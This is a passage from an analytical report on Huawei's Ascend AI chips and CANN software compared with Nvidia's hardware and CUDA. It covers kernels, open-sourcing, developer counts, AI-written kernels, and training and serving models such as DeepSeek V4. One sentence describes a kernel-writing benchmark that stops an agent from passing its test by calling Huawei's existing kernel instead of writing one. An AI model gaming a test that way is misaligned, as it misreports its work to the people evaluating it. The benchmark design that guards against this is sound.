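If Huawei keeps its dates, the gap should narrow at least until Feynman, the generation after Rubin, arrives. Epoch AI's central estimate for Rubin Ultra is 38 PFLOPS, little more than Rubin, and Nvidia's largest Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly slipped to 2028, so Huawei is bringing the 960DT forward at a good time. But Huawei would still be about four years behind with the 980, which would slightly exceed the B300 that Nvidia shipped in 2025. The 980 would have about half the FP8 compute of a Rubin chip from 2026.

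Nvidia's Feynman should widen the gap again. Epoch AI expects it in 2028, with stacked logic on a 1.6-nanometre process, two years before the first folded Ascend. Feynman would have almost four times as many transistors per square millimetre as the Ascend 970. The gap in memory speed is smaller, which helps Huawei's chips when generating answers. Rubin's 22 TB/s is 5.5 times the 950DT's speed, and in 2028 Rubin Ultra's may be only about twice the 970's.

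Huawei compares better on whole systems, but the cut to 4,096 chips has reduced its lead. At 16 EFLOPS in FP4, the Atlas 960E would have about six times the compute of a Rubin NVL72, using 57 times as many chips. On Epoch AI's central estimate, the 576-chip Rubin Ultra system would pass it in 2028 with about 22 EFLOPS. The original Atlas 960, at 60 EFLOPS, would have stayed well ahead. In 2025, Xu said the Atlas 950 would beat the 576-chip system "on all fronts", but the version on sale has less than a tenth of that system's likely FP4 compute.

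Limits on manufacturing are enough to explain why Huawei uses clusters of modest chips. Cooter suggests that clusters might also attract less attention from regulators than one very powerful chip, but Huawei has been under sanctions since 2019.

Adding up chips also leaves out how fast they can exchange data. Epoch AI points out that all 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed at once, while in Huawei's largest designs the speed depends on where the chips sit and how busy the links between them are. Huawei doesn't publish the standard measure of this, which is how much data can pass between two halves of the machine at once.

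## CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA

Customers can use the chips on Huawei's roadmap only if software turns their models into instructions those chips can run. Most researchers write models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that began at Meta, and a PyTorch program contains no instructions for any particular chip. CUDA and its libraries supply those instructions for Nvidia GPUs, and CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) supplies them for Huawei's Ascend chips.

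### From PyTorch to the chip

PyTorch breaks a model into operators, such as multiplying two matrices or adding two lists of numbers. A kernel is the program that carries out an operator on a chip. PyTorch's core library has almost 200 operators and the full library has more than 540, according to *Triton for MTIA* (2026), a paper on programming Meta's own accelerator. A chip company needs kernels for most of them, in several number formats, and the popular kernels have to be fast at every input size customers use.

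| Layer | What it does | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework adapter | Passes PyTorch's operators to the chip's software | Part of PyTorch itself | torch_npu, an add-on |
| Graph compiler | Examines many operators together, merges some and plans the use of memory | TorchInductor, TensorRT | GE (graph engine) |
| Operator library | Supplies ready-made kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN | CANN's operator libraries |
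| Kernel languages | Let programmers write new kernels | CUDA C++, Triton, cuTile | Ascend C, Triton-Ascend, PyPTO |
| Communication library | Moves and adds up results across chips | NCCL | HCCL |

A program can skip the graph compiler and run its operators one at a time, which programmers call eager mode. Eager mode is easier to debug but slower, because the chip writes each result to memory and reads it back for the next operator.

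If the library has no suitable kernel, the program stops or falls back on slow general-purpose code. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), which tracked DeepSeek's V4 Pro model on several companies' chips, shows how slow that code can be. On launch day, AMD's MI355X gave each user only one or two tokens per second. Within about a month, AMD's engineers had raised throughput more than a hundredfold on the same chip, almost entirely by replacing general PyTorch code with proper kernels.

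### One attention operation on both platforms

Attention is the step in which a language model works out how much each earlier token matters to the current one. For every token the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. With these stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d the length of a key, the operation is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V.

To compute attention, the chip multiplies queries by keys to get scores, turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1 (the softmax), and uses the weights to average the values. In eager mode without a special kernel, these three steps run as separate operators. With a prompt of 4,096 tokens, each attention head produces 16.8 million scores in every layer, or 34 MB in FP16, and a model can have 64 heads per layer. The chip then spends much of its time moving scores in and out of memory.

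Both companies' libraries therefore include a fused kernel that does the whole operation at once. The usual method, FlashAttention, works through the scores in small tiles and keeps a running output. When a new tile contains a higher score than any before it, the kernel must rescale that output.

Nvidia's GPUs suit this method because the units that multiply matrices and those that compute the softmax share fast local memory. The Ascend 910 puts these units in separate cores. Each die has 24 "cube" cores for matrix multiplication and 48 "vector" cores for everything else, according to *AMLA* (2025), a paper on an attention kernel for the chip. The two kinds of core can exchange data only through the die's large shared cache and its HBM. A straightforward kernel therefore has to send each tile of scores from a cube core to a vector core for the softmax, send the weights back, and then send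 the output to a vector core for rescaling.

The AMLA kernel addresses a problem that CUDA programmers barely have. It makes the rescaling more efficient by replacing multiplication with addition. A computer stores a floating-point number as digits and an exponent, so adding to the exponent multiplies the number by a power of two.

Memory delays are also harder to hide on the older Ascends. An Nvidia GPU keeps thousands of threads ready and switches to another whenever one has to wait for data. *Towards Efficient Multi-Scale Deformable Attention on NPU* (2025) explains that this is not feasible on the 910B, which has a small number of powerful cores. Its programmers have to schedule each transfer in advance, so that new data arrives just as a core finishes with the old.

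The kernel also has to divide the work among the cores. *From Experience to Expertise* (2026), a paper on generating Ascend kernels, includes code for an attention kernel that creates one task per token for each group of up to 16 heads. For a single new token in a model whose 128 heads share one set of keys, this creates eight tasks, enough for only a third of the cube cores on a 910 die.

A program can also slow down when it splits its work into more blocks than the chip has cores. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, timed memory reads on an Ascend 950PR with 56 vector cores. The test took 182 nanoseconds with 56 blocks and 391 with 64, apparently because the extra eight had to wait for a second round. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which covers training DeepSeek models on the 910C, describes a generic kernel that split its work into 4,096 blocks. The team rewrote it in Ascend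 C with 48, one for each vector core on a die, and credits much of the speed-up to that change. Rewriting the code that encodes word order made it 2.3 times as fast in the forward pass and 3.5 times in the backward pass.

The Ascend 950 removes some of these difficulties. Its cube and vector cores can exchange data on the chip, as Singh (2026) reports in *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*. Programmers can also write GPU-style threads. But engineers wrote their 910C kernels around the old limits, so they will have to retune many of them for the 950. Huawei's yearly release cycle could make this a regular task. Shan and Patel also found many variants of the 950 with different numbers of cores, which makes it risky to hard-code the number of blocks.

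Errors in the results are harder to notice than lost speed. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. In FP16, adding 1 to 2048 twice gives 2048, because the format cannot store 2049, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2050. Kernels usually add in a more precise format to keep such differences small, but two chips or two communication libraries may still give slightly different answers.

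Ordinary bugs can do more harm, and they happen on CUDA too. Nvidia's serving software, TensorRT-LLM, had a kernel that worked only for models with an internal width of 4,096, while V4 Pro's is 7,168. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia's engineers removed the check that raised the error, and for over a week the software produced corrupted output without crashing. Outside users found the bug and wrote the fix. CUDA has far more users than CANN to find such bugs, and V4 Pro's users also had two other programs that worked on Nvidia's chips from the first day.

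### How Huawei opened CANN

Nvidia has kept CUDA closed-source through nearly two decades of development (TrendForce, 2025), and it still became the standard. Huawei has less to lose by publishing its code, and it announced in August 2025 that it would make CANN open-source. In IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025), Xu explained the decision by asking, "Why keep it hidden?" and arguing that an ecosystem grows only if many people use the software.

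In September, Zhang Dixuan, who ran the Ascend business, promised to publish all of CANN's operators on the Chinese code-hosting site GitCode by the end of the month, according to Huawei's *Ascend* (2025). The graph engine, Ascend C and MindIE (Huawei's software for running models) were to follow in December.

Xu promised more openness for some layers of CANN than for others. His pledge covered CANN "based on existing Ascend 910B/910C design", according to The Digital Insider's *Huawei details open-source AI development roadmap at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025), so it did not extend to software for future chips. For the compiler and the virtual instruction set (a stable layer between compiled programs and the hardware), he promised only open interfaces, as Tech-Now's *Huawei's Open-Source AI Push at Huawei Connect 2025* explains. Outsiders can connect their own tools to such interfaces without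 seeing the code behind them.

In August 2026 Huawei also published AscendNPU IR, the intermediate code that its BiSheng compiler works on, and Triton-Ascend, which runs kernels written in the Triton language. Singh reports that this release includes support for the 950. The main part Huawei has not promised to open is the compiler's final stage, which produces the chip's machine code.

Huawei's announcements called the release open source but didn't name a licence. It published the operator code under its own CANN Open Software License, which allows people to change and share the code only for systems with Huawei's AI chips. This doesn't meet the usual definition of open source, which rules out limits on how people use the software. The restriction makes commercial sense for a company that earns its money from hardware, because Cambricon, a Chinese competitor, cannot simply adapt Huawei's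 kernels to its own chips.

IEEE ComSoc also reports a pledge of 15 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) a year for five years for "ecosystem development" and open-source computing in general. CANN will get only part of this, but the yearly amount is about 8% of what Huawei spent on research and development in 2025. Zhang separately promised developers 1,500 PFLOPS of computing power and 30,000 development boards a year. If he meant 16-bit compute, 1,500 PFLOPS is about five full Atlas 900 A3 systems, a small share of the thousand Huawei has deployed.

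### What the developer figures measure

At Huawei Connect in September 2026, Wang said that Ascend's ecosystem had passed its turning point. Huawei's press text, which 财经网 published, supports this with figures for developers, outside projects and models trained on Ascend.

Outside developers make up 61% of CANN's developers, according to the text, and outnumber Huawei's own for the first time. 李 describes this as a share of all developers, which may include people who contributed once and left. Outside developers are not necessarily independent of Huawei, which offers internships and rewards for completing tasks, according to Singh, and works with universities that teach CANN.

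Huawei also reports more than 5,200 active developers a month. 财联社's *华为：昇腾已跨过生态拐点* (2026), which quotes Huawei's head of computing strategy, Zhu Zhaosheng, calls the same figure a monthly average of active users. Neither report defines "active", so a user might only download code or report a fault. If the 61% applied to this group, it would contain about 3,200 outsiders. Zhu added that the community merges more than 30,000 lines of new code a day, which indicates activity but not quality, especially now that AI writes so much code.

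Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 gives 5.9 million developers for CUDA and its other software tools, about a thousand times Huawei's 5,200. But Nvidia's figure covers people who use its tools, whereas Huawei's covers people active in the project that develops CANN. Somebody who trains a model on an Ascend through PyTorch may never visit that project. Estimates for CUDA alone vary, and Hermes's blog post *DeepSeek Open-Sources Six Tools for Huawei's Ascend Chips* (2026) gives four million without a source. Huawei claims 4.16 million developers for its Kunpeng processors, which shows how much the definition matters. Many times more people surely program for Nvidia than for Ascend, but we can't calculate the ratio from these figures.

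Huawei says more than 90 outside open-source projects support Ascend. It names PyTorch, Triton, vLLM (which serves models to users) and veRL (which trains them by reinforcement learning), all of which are important. But support can mean anything from code that the project's own team tests to an add-on that Huawei's engineers maintain. When DeepSeek released an experimental model in autumn 2025, the Ascend version of vLLM quickly supported it, but Tom's Hardware noted that the instructions included steps for installing custom operators.

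Developers can also now install Ascend support from PyTorch's own website, which Huawei says is a first for a Chinese platform. Newcomers no longer have to search for it, and their versions of PyTorch and the adapter are more likely to match, but the change doesn't add any kernels.

Huawei will have to share the attention of PyTorch's developers with other companies. In September 2026, Cambricon and Alibaba Cloud joined the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees the framework, at its highest membership level, according to PyTorch's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai*. Each has a seat on the foundation's governing board. Cambricon is working to make PyTorch independent of any particular chip, which would help Huawei compete with Nvidia but would also make it easier for Cambricon to compete with Huawei.

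### Does CUDA still matter to the leading laboratories?

Liao doesn't expect Huawei to win by matching CUDA's numbers. In the fuller version that 母 records, he argues that models have become so complicated and finely divided that programs written only in PyTorch no longer run efficiently. So even algorithm researchers must write very large kernels that combine many operators, and they need new languages to do it. He says these languages are gradually replacing CUDA, and he thinks the two sides' software is at or close to parity. Guo had made a similar point to Huawei's recruits.

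There is good evidence that large kernels matter. Shan and colleagues report that V4 Pro's performance on Nvidia's B300 tripled in less than a week, thanks largely to a kernel that handles many of the model's experts together instead of one at a time. That kernel is part of DeepGEMM, a library that DeepSeek wrote. A laboratory that writes more of its own software depends less on the libraries built for CUDA over two decades.

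DeepSeek supplies the best evidence for the new languages. It now writes most of the operators for training its V4 models in TileLang, according to *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (杨, 2026). In such a language, the programmer describes what happens to a tile of a matrix and leaves much of the detailed work to the compiler. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek published a version of TileLang for Ascend and said that every TileLang operator it uses in training has a fast Ascend counterpart. It also released Ascend versions of its libraries for matrix multiplication, communication between chips and sparse attention, among others.

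TileLang still depends on the layers below it. The Ascend version wraps Ascend C instructions, and the Nvidia version relies on CUDA. That is enough for Huawei, because laboratories can keep using CUDA as long as they write in a language that CANN also supports.

However, moving a kernel is easier than making it fast. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) points out that Triton kernels can run on different companies' GPUs but still need hand optimisation and do not perform equally well on all of them. The kernel with 4,096 blocks in *SLAI T-Rex* was written in Triton and ran correctly on the Ascend, but the engineers had to go back to Huawei's own language to get good speed.

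DeepSeek also had help that few customers can expect. By its own account, Huawei's team supported the work without reservation. Shan and Patel, outsiders who have tested the chip, see the release as a trade in which Huawei provides chips and basic software, and DeepSeek provides demanding work and excellent engineers. They still call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed".

According to China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design*, both CUDA and CANN supported DeepSeek V4 when it came out, whereas only CUDA had fully supported V3 at its launch. That is progress for CANN, but Shan and colleagues report that DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Ascend in mind, so a model whose makers had never spoken to Huawei would be a better test. Shan and colleagues saw "the CUDA moat at work" on V4's launch day, when V4 Pro ran on Nvidia's chips in both vLLM and its competitor SGLang, mostly without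 major problems, and even the difficult set-up that spreads one model over many machines worked.

Nvidia argues that customers should judge the whole system. It reports that its GB200 rack serves V4 Pro at more than 150 tokens per second per user, and expects further gains from improving its hardware, number formats and CUDA kernels together. This is consistent with Liao's view, since both assume that custom kernels matter. It also suggests that Nvidia would keep its advantage if developers switched languages, because its engineers can optimise for any language that becomes popular. Nvidia already has its own tile language, cuTile.

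Liao's argument therefore applies well to perhaps half a dozen Chinese laboratories. It has little bearing on the schools and hospitals among Huawei's 370 customers, which don't write kernels and need standard software to work when they install it.

### Kernels written by AI

Huawei's engineers doubt that people can write all the necessary kernels by hand. Gao, Pan and Su (2026) argue in *CANN Bench* that new models and number formats add operators faster than programmers can write kernels for them. AI could write the rest, and several groups have tested how well it does so.

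*AscendCraft* (Wen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that early attempts to have language models write Ascend C directly almost never produced correct kernels. The paper attributes this to a specialised programming model, sparse documentation and a lack of public examples. In its method, the AI first writes the kernel in a simpler language, guided by expert examples, and then translates it into Ascend C in stages under fixed rules. Of the resulting kernels, 46.2% were at least as fast as PyTorch in eager mode, a fairly easy standard because eager mode doesn't merge operators.

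AI models are better at writing kernels for Nvidia's hardware than for Huawei's. *TileBench* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 up to ten rounds to write each kernel and counted only the kernels that were correct.

| Model | Language | Operators with a kernel faster than PyTorch (of 45) | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Triton | 38 | 4.12 times |
| GPT-5.5 | cuTile | 36 | 3.46 times |
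| Claude Opus 4.7 | Triton | 38 | 3.57 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | cuTile | 33 | 3.16 times |

The tests and models differ from those in *AscendCraft*, so the gap between 46% and 84% doesn't measure the difference between the chips. But the lower scores for cuTile, which is newer than Triton, fit Wen and colleagues' explanation that AI needs examples. This gives Huawei a good reason to open CANN, perhaps a better one than attracting human volunteers, because future models can learn from every operator it publishes.

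Programmers can also use Triton instead of Ascend C. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) describes an agent that receives an operator to implement, reads guides to Ascend's version of Triton, writes a kernel and tests it for correctness and speed. The agent may use PyTorch to reshape data but not to compute, because it could otherwise pass the test by calling Huawei's existing kernel instead of writing one. Gao and colleagues' benchmark sets a harder standard by comparing AI-written kernels with the limits of the chip and the algorithm.

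AI might eventually replace part of the compiler as well. In *AI as a Compiler* (2026), researchers had a language model translate twelve Triton kernels directly into Nvidia's low-level code. The translated kernels ran at 0.83 to 2.23 times the speed of the ordinary compiler's output. The researchers think this could shorten the time needed to prepare software for a new chip, which would help Huawei more than Nvidia. They also warn that it requires much stronger correctness checks. The TensorRT-LLM fault is an example of the danger, because that kernel worked perfectly at the one size it was designed for.

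If new languages and AI make it easy to leave CUDA, they will make it easy to leave CANN too. In December 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software that serves its V4.1 Flash model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that it runs on both the Ascend 950 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A laboratory with code like that can buy whichever chip is better or easier to get. Huawei would gain customers it could not have won before, but without the lock-in that made Nvidia so profitable.

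## AI models trained and run on Ascend chips

Guo told Huawei's recruits that any model in the world should run efficiently on Ascend. Running a finished model is the easiest thing a developer can do with a chip, because after a crash the operator can restart it and repeat the request. Fine-tuning, or post-training, adjusts a finished model for particular tasks and needs several times as much memory as running it. Training a model from the start, or pre-training, can occupy thousands of chips for months, and a small numerical error that recurs at every step can spoil the result. A chip that runs a model well may therefore be a poor choice for training one.

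### Huawei's count of 40 models

In the press text that 财经网 published in September 2026, Huawei says developers have natively trained more than 40 models on Ascend and CANN. Huawei doesn't name the models or say whether "natively trained" covers further training of existing ones. Huawei and China Telecom say they have trained at least six models from scratch, counting each size separately. A total of 40 is therefore believable, but a few developers could have trained most of them.

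In the same text, Huawei calls Ascend the only technical route in China that supports pre-training, a claim that is too strong if taken literally. Baidu reported in 2025 that it had trained Qianfan-VL, a family of models for images and text, entirely on its own Kunlun chips, using 5,000 of them for a single task. Baidu started from existing language models, so the claim could still be true of large language models trained from scratch. Huawei's competitors have published much less about such runs than Huawei has.

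Huawei has no such lead in running models. According to TrendForce, both Huawei's and Cambricon's chips could run DeepSeek-V4 on the day it came out in April 2026.

### Running finished models

DeepSeek now uses Ascend 950 chips to serve V4.1 Flash to paying customers. On December 1, 2026, it disclosed figures from two hours of this service, according to TechNode. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens. Half of users received the first token of their answer within 277 milliseconds, and later tokens arrived at about 138 per second, much faster than people read.

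The short wait depends on caching. A chatbot or coding agent usually resends the whole conversation with each request, so DeepSeek stores the intermediate results for text it has already processed. Without the cache, the chips would have to process about 350,000 tokens per second for each request. DeepSeek's figures show that Ascend chips can run a fast commercial service, but they don't include the number of chips required or the cost.

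MiniMax, another leading Chinese laboratory, says its M4 model produces 1,589 tokens per second per chip on the 950DT, about as many as competing models produce on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). That is impressive, because the Nvidia chip has several times the computing power and twice the memory speed. But MiniMax measured its own model and compared it with different ones. If memory speed limits both chips, M4 must need only about half as much data from memory per token as its competitors do. MiniMax also moves some of M4's cache to solid-state drives to work around the 950DT's small memory. The result therefore reflects the model and its software at least as much as the chip.

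Customers without that kind of engineering team can find Ascend chips much harder to use. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes two projects at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, that used a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded the answers of twenty other models. In the other, a version of V4-Flash that can also process images was tested on questions about pictures.

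Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of Ascend's version of vLLM to get both projects working. Many of the faults appeared only when he combined features that worked separately. The most dangerous one appeared when he split the model into two groups of layers on different chips. The software merged several streams of data at the boundary that it should have kept separate, which corrupted the answers without producing an error message.

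Under sustained load, the chips sometimes stopped with memory errors that Yu couldn't trace. He ran a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Throughput was highest with about four streams of requests and fell when he added more. He also found it safest to turn off speculative decoding, a common technique for generating answers faster.

Both projects eventually worked, and the image model scored at least as well as the reference version. Yu concludes that "the hardware is capable" and that the main burden is the engineering needed to get correct results and keep getting them. He studied one server and one version of the software, chose difficult models, and gives no timings for Nvidia chips.

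### Models from outside China

Some non-Chinese models already run on Ascend. China Telecom's cloud company has trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on the older 910B, and a chip that can train a model can also run it. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a technical report from Huawei's model team, describes its model's basic architecture as similar to Llama 3's, so many of the same kernels will work for both. Other open models with a conventional design should be fairly easy to run.

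Models with unusual designs need new kernels, which Chinese laboratories increasingly write themselves or with Huawei's help. American developers have little commercial reason to write kernels for Ascend chips, and they also face legal risk because the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using the chips anywhere could violate US export controls. Huawei can still adapt open American models itself once they are released.

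### Fine-tuning a model with 1.6 trillion parameters

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the largest model that researchers have publicly described fine-tuning on Ascend chips. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reports that Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen used at least 1,000 of Huawei's chips. They adjusted all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters, whereas many methods that need less computing power change only a small fraction. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, one of the three institutions, describes the work in its technical report, *SLAI T-Rex*.

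The researchers began with an openly published recipe for training V4-Pro on the 910C. That recipe reached an MFU of only 11.67%. They divided the model differently among the chips, reorganised communication and rewrote slow kernels, which raised MFU to 34.22%. A customer who followed the published recipe would need nearly three times as many chips to train at the same speed.

Before these changes, communication took up 52% of the chips' kernel execution time, although chips can do some of it while they calculate. A supernode therefore doesn't remove communication delays by itself, but its fast links did help with sending tokens to the model's experts and back. This step is often the main difficulty with such models, but here it took under 8% of the time. Most of the other communication time went on combining results from chips that shared the same layers or held copies of them, and on passing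 results from one group of layers to the next.

V4's attention mechanism caused a different kind of delay. It saves work by using only selected earlier tokens, but their data is scattered around memory. The attention kernels took about a quarter of calculation time, and for most of that the arithmetic units were idle while the chip moved data.

These figures allow a rough comparison with Nvidia. If the MFU refers to the 910C's 16-bit peak, each chip did about 0.27 PFLOPS of useful work. Meta reported an MFU of around 40% when it trained Llama 3.1 on the H100, or about 0.4 PFLOPS per chip, so a well-tuned 910C did about two-thirds as much as an H100. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Huawei, because V4-Pro is harder to train efficiently than Llama. Independent timings of the same training job on Ascend and a recent Nvidia chip would be far more useful, as would a comparison of cost.

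The fine-tuning also made the model better at operations research, which includes turning a scheduling or transport problem described in words into mathematics that a computer can solve. V4-Pro's average score on four tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. The smaller V4-Flash improved from 60.5% to 71.8% and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini by four points.

Small models need much less equipment. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes training a seven-billion-parameter Pangu model, on a single server of eight 910B chips, to stop reasoning once it has the answer. The training had to run without PyTorch's compiler, which didn't support Ascend, but the method worked as it had on Nvidia hardware.

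### Models trained from the start

Huawei and China Telecom have published the most detailed accounts of pre-training on Ascend. The table also includes the fine-tuning of V4-Pro for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Kind of training | Ascend chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 135 billion | From the start | 8,192 | Over 50% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | 718 billion | From the start | About 6,000 | 30.0% |
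| TeleChat3-MoE, largest version | China Telecom, with Huawei | 1,119 billion | From the start | 8,192 | Not given |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek; Shenzhen researchers fine-tuned it | 1,600 billion | Fine-tuning | At least 1,000 | 34.2% |

Pangu Ultra has the highest MFU partly because it is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The chips do the same work at each step and don't have to send tokens to different experts. Huawei's engineers also divided the layers into smaller pieces, which cut the share of time that groups of chips sat idle waiting for one another from 30% to 7%. They trained the model on 13.2 trillion tokens and report that it beats the largest Llama 3.1 model on almost all major language tests and is competitive with DeepSeek-R1.

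Despite its high MFU, Pangu Ultra took a lot of compute to train, about 10²⁵ operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, needed about a third as many because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Most leading Chinese laboratories now build mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3, so an MFU of 30% on such a model is a better guide to what customers can expect than 50% on a dense one.

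*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) explains how Huawei reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 30%. An earlier set-up with about 4,000 chips had an MFU of 18.9% and processed 610,000 tokens per second. The improved one, with about 6,000 chips, processed 1.46 million. At that speed, training on ten trillion tokens would take about 80 days without interruptions.

Huawei got part of this speed by choosing a model that suited the chip. Its engineers narrowed the possible designs to about 10,000 and simulated how fast each would train and run on Ascend. One of the eight fastest matched DeepSeek-V3 in width and in its number of layers and experts. Huawei picked a wider version because Ascend has a lot of computing power relative to the speed of its memory and links, and wider layers require more arithmetic for each piece of data. Fitting the model to the chip is sensible engineering, but it is the reverse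 of what Guo described, and outside customers arrive with their own designs.

China Telecom's models are better evidence that the method works outside Huawei, though Huawei helped. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training three models, with between 105 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, entirely on Ascend. Many of the paper's contributors work for Huawei, and the team used Huawei's MindSpore framework instead of PyTorch.

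Liu and colleagues report that before one large run, the error during training followed a different path on Ascend than on another type of hardware. They compared intermediate results step by step and found that the frameworks used on the two systems applied weight decay, a small correction that keeps parameters from growing too large, in different ways. A team with only one type of hardware might never have noticed the difference.

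Another problem was a power-saving feature that slows an Ascend chip's clock when its tasks are very short, which it registers as a light workload. Mixture-of-experts models contain many short tasks, so chips slowed down during training. A change to the chips' built-in software raised throughput by 25% to 30% on 4,096 chips. China Telecom needed access to Huawei's engineers for that kind of repair.

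*Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a 35% relative improvement in MFU from further tuning of Huawei's training system. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI questioned whether this model was trained from scratch, arguing that its parameters were suspiciously similar to those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Huawei denied having built on another company's model. The dispute doesn't affect the two larger Pangu models, but it is another reason to want a list of the 40 models that describes how developers trained each one.

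Two other Chinese companies say they have trained models on Ascend. In January 2026, Zhipu presented GLM-Image, an image generator, and said it had trained the model entirely on Huawei's servers. iFlytek says it trains its Spark models on Chinese hardware. The United States had blacklisted both companies, along with Huawei, and China Telecom is state-owned. All three had stronger reasons than most companies to avoid Nvidia, so their choice doesn't show that Ascend was the better product.

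### What the leading laboratories train on

The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had tried that year to train a model on Ascend chips, which the authorities had encouraged it to use after the success of R1. DeepSeek reportedly ran into persistent technical problems and couldn't complete a successful training run, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for running models.

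Huawei had published its results for Pangu Ultra MoE three months earlier, so Ascend chips could evidently train a model of that size. But Huawei had chosen the model's design and could change any part of the software, whereas DeepSeek had its own design and had to keep up with competitors.

The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei said its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, a model in DeepSeek's next generation, V4. DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia's chips. According to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that it tested its method of spreading experts over many chips on both Nvidia's and Huawei's hardware.

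One change in V4's design suits Huawei's supernodes well. DeepSeek-V3 could send each token only to experts on a few servers, which limited traffic over slow links. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that DeepSeek removed that limit and reorganised how it divides the work to keep training efficient. The supernodes' faster links between servers reduce the delay from any extra traffic, though Nvidia's large racks offer the same advantage.

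There is now technical evidence that Nvidia's chips played a large part. In a study for Unemployment Labs, Will DePue looked for traces of hardware in the parameters that laboratories publish. Before training, a computer fills a model with random numbers, and traces of them remain in the finished parameters. Different generations of GPU can produce different numbers from the same starting instructions because they divide the work differently. DePue searched for the combination of hardware and settings that reproduced the traces.

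Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group match the fingerprint of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. The companies' earlier models match the fingerprint of Nvidia's older Hopper generation. The study confirmed the Blackwell match on real chips for V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

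The method identifies the hardware on which a laboratory created a model's initial parameters. A laboratory could create them on one chip and then train the model on others, but it would have little reason to. Huawei's statement about V4-Flash can also be true, because DeepSeek may have created and pre-trained the model on Blackwell and then used Ascend for a later stage.

In late 2026, several of China's best-known laboratories probably still do most of their pre-training on Nvidia hardware. At least two of the four, DeepSeek and MiniMax, also run models on Ascend. This division makes sense for a laboratory with a limited number of Nvidia chips, which it can keep for the work that is hardest to move to Ascend.

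### Xu's forecast for 2027

Xu expects this to change soon. He told reporters in September 2026 that "starting from next year, a lot of AI model training" would use supernodes with the 950DT, according to Huawei's English summary. He said test results were good and that supply would be the limit. "A lot" is vague and could mean only two or three large customers.

In 母's fuller version, Xu says leading laboratories most like the higher MFU when training on the 950, and that Huawei's engineers can help them achieve it. When a reporter asked what laboratories wanted Huawei to improve in the 950DT, Liao mainly described past software problems and how far Huawei had closed the gap, and did not mention any current complaints.

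DeepSeek's next model, V5, will be the most important test of training on Ascend chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train it on them, according to industry sources quoted by the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily and cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The Ascend 950 would be the main training hardware, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026). The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

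DeepSeek is better prepared than it was in 2025. It has written Ascend versions of its main software libraries and has used the 950 in its commercial service for months. *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (Hess, 2026) reports that DeepSeek is also influencing the design of Huawei's future chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or perhaps 2027.

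The main uncertainty is scale. The largest pre-training runs that Huawei and China Telecom have described used 8,192 chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install about 20 times as many in Inner Mongolia, and a run on all of them would have correspondingly more failures. If DeepSeek publishes V5's parameters, outsiders can look for traces of Nvidia hardware in them, as DePue did with V4-Flash. A match with Blackwell would cast serious doubt on the claim that most of the training ran on Ascend chips. Finding no match would be weaker evidence, because DeepSeek now knows what outsiders will look for.

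## Huawei's sales, supply limits and share of the Chinese market

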